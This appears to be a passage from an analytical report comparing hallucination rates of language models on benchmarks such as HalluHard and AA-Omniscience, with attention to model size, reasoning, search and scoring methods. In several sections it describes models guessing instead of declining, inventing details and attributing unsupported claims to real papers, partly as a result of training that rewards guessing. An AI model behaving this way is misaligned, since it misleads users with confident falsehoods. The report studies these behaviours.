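| Model | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8% | |
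| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.8% | |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76.8% | |
| GLM-4.7, thinking | 77.1% | |
| Kimi K2, thinking | 80.1% | |

Within the GPT-5 and Claude families, larger models hallucinated less, as the memory view predicts. Newer models also did better. With thinking on, the hallucination rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's rate without thinking was 71.8%, so comparing that figure with GPT-5.2 Thinking's overstates the effect of the newer version. The open models (DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) did worse than the leading commercial ones.

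On short questions, model size seems to affect knowledge much more than the tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that accuracy correlates closely with size. However, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy when it came out but a hallucination rate of 88%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines most of the questions it can't answer. The memory view is therefore right that larger models store more facts, but storing more facts doesn't make a model decline to answer when it lacks one.

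Fan and colleagues found a further sign that partial knowledge can lead to hallucination. They asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and research papers and others about works the researchers had invented. Models often declined the questions about invented works but gave false answers about obscure real ones. This suggests that a missing fact alone is not enough to cause a hallucination, since the invented works would otherwise have caused at least as many. The result fits the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude, where a familiar name can stop the model from declining by default even when it lacks the requested detail.

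### The reasoning models of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card reporting their test results. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1. Many commentators concluded that reasoning made models less truthful.

o3 may have given more wrong answers than o1 because it declined fewer questions. Accuracy was 47% for o1, 59% for o3 and 36% for o4-mini. If the models declined every question they got neither right nor wrong, o1 declined 37% and o3 only 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 would then have given 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. o3 scores higher if the test counts only accuracy, but if a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26.

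OpenAI said in the system card that o3's answers contained more claims overall, and so more right and wrong ones, but that more research was needed to explain this. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's small size, since smaller models contain less knowledge. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, suggested that the reinforcement learning used for these models amplified problems that ordinary post-training usually limits. Later experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which rewarding only right answers made models abstain less, are consistent with Transluce's explanation, but nobody outside OpenAI could test it on o3 itself.

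Later results show that reasoning does not always have this effect. In HalluHard, reasoning lowered the hallucination rate of GPT-5 by 7 percentage points and that of GPT-5.2 by 5, but made no meaningful difference to DeepSeek. On the short questions, GPT-5.2 declined to answer much more often when it reasoned, while DeepSeek tended to decline less often. Fan and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that reasoning reduces abstention. The effect evidently depends on the model, and probably on how its developers trained it to reason.

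More reasoning does not always reduce hallucination either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Both models cited more sources as effort increased, and a longer, more detailed answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

The view that models fail to use what they know predicted that reasoning would help, and it explains DeepSeek's results fairly well. Reasoning removed almost three quarters of DeepSeek's errors on TrapQA, where the model usually knew the decisive facts. HalluHard's questions require details of particular papers and guidelines, which the weights may not contain and reasoning cannot recover if they are missing.

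### What search fixes

Search almost solves the problem for short questions about well-documented facts. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking with search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark in which about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong. This result supports any explanation in which models hallucinate because they lack facts that a web page could supply.

Search helped less in HalluHard. It halved the overall rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but the judge still rejected 30% of its claims or coding responses. The results for research questions separate wrong references from unsupported content:

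| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four fifths of the reference failures in both models, but only 30% of the content failures for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 65% for Claude. After searching, the models usually cited a real paper but often attributed claims to it that it did not contain. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because titles are repeated across the web while the details appear only in the full text. Many of the papers were PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

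Some of these errors therefore still come from missing information, because the search returned only a title and a summary while the answer required the whole paper. A model could decline to give such details, and the views based on poor self-assessment and rewards for guessing better explain why it doesn't. Search also didn't help in some fields. GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse with search on legal questions (35.6% with search, 33.5% without), as did Claude on programming (29.0% and 25.7%).

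In most fields, the hallucination rate rose with each turn of a conversation. Programming was the exception, perhaps because the follow-up questions there became narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later.

### The models of 2026

When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, scoring zero. A year later the best score was 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. This change lowered most models' scores, so the two versions are not directly comparable. The shares of wrong answers below and the two entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

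| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | 5% |

The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between the two Gemini 3 models, and Artificial Analysis lists almost the same accuracy for both. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and only one fewer right answer. If it had declined more questions at random, it would have lost more right answers. A model can evidently have usable information about which of its answers are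 doubtful, and one version can act on it much more than another. This fits the view that hallucination depends heavily on rewards for guessing, although Google may have changed more than the rewards.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models later fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The share of all questions that the model got wrong must therefore have fallen by more than 40%, whatever its exact accuracy.

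Claude Opus 5.5 comes second on the newer version of the test, with a score of 48. Its accuracy was 66% at a slightly lower effort setting. If it was equally accurate at both settings, it answered about 18% of all questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly one half. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its overall score is not among the top three. It can therefore have answered no more than about 48% of the questions fully correctly, which is at least 20 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.1.

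### Progress in coding and mathematics

Models that perform better in other areas have not reliably hallucinated less. GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's overall index but had a hallucination rate of 86%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model completed 82.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a hallucination rate of 92%, though it shared first place on Artificial Analysis's coding index when Claude Opus 5 came out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 had a better knowledge score than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but answered more often when it was uncertain.

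GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts. It scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder version of the benchmark, compared with 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same score as Astra on the coding index but a hallucination rate of about 69%, compared with Astra's 51%, though the two rates come from different versions of the test. Jackson and colleagues observed in 2025 that general ability does not reliably predict factual reliability.

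Such results are hard to reconcile with the broad form of the view that networks fail outside their training data. The same models that solve previously unsolved problems still invent answers to questions about published facts. This pattern is less surprising if coding and mathematics depend mainly on regularities, which a model can apply to new cases, while the knowledge test depends on facts that it must have stored.

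Newer models did not do better on every test. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' claims against an artificial grid world, so knowledge of the real world should matter little. On its 12 hardest settings, the average hallucination rate was 15.5% for o3, 17.1% for GPT-5.5 with thinking and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking. The differences are small, but they show no sign of progress in the year after o3.

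### How much of the improvement is real

Much of the fall in hallucination rates comes from changes in when models decline to answer, and users may not find every such change an improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy 10% of the overall index and a low hallucination rate another 5%. With these weights, if a model answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues had asked for mainstream scores that penalise guessing, as this one does. However, the test prompt also tells models to abstain when unsure, an instruction people rarely add to their own questions, so a model could be more cautious in the test than in ordinary use.

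Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, seems to be a minor problem here. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Contamination should raise scores on the public questions, but across 86 models the average score on them was 0.2 points lower than on the private ones.

The choice of questions could matter more. The company tried the original questions on leading models of 2025 and kept a set that was hard enough for them. This puts those models at a disadvantage, since some questions are in the test because those models got them wrong. A newer model with different gaps in its knowledge would score better even if it knew no more overall. The effect can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated so much less than Gemini 3 Pro, since their accuracy was almost the same, but it may exaggerate the growth in knowledge since 2025.

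AA-Omniscience tests models without search, so its results are harder to apply to the many assistants that can look things up. HalluHard includes search, but the newest models it tests date from late 2025, and its judge agreed with human reviewers on only 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. A fall in the hallucination rate without search would matter most for questions that the web can't answer, where the model must guess or decline.
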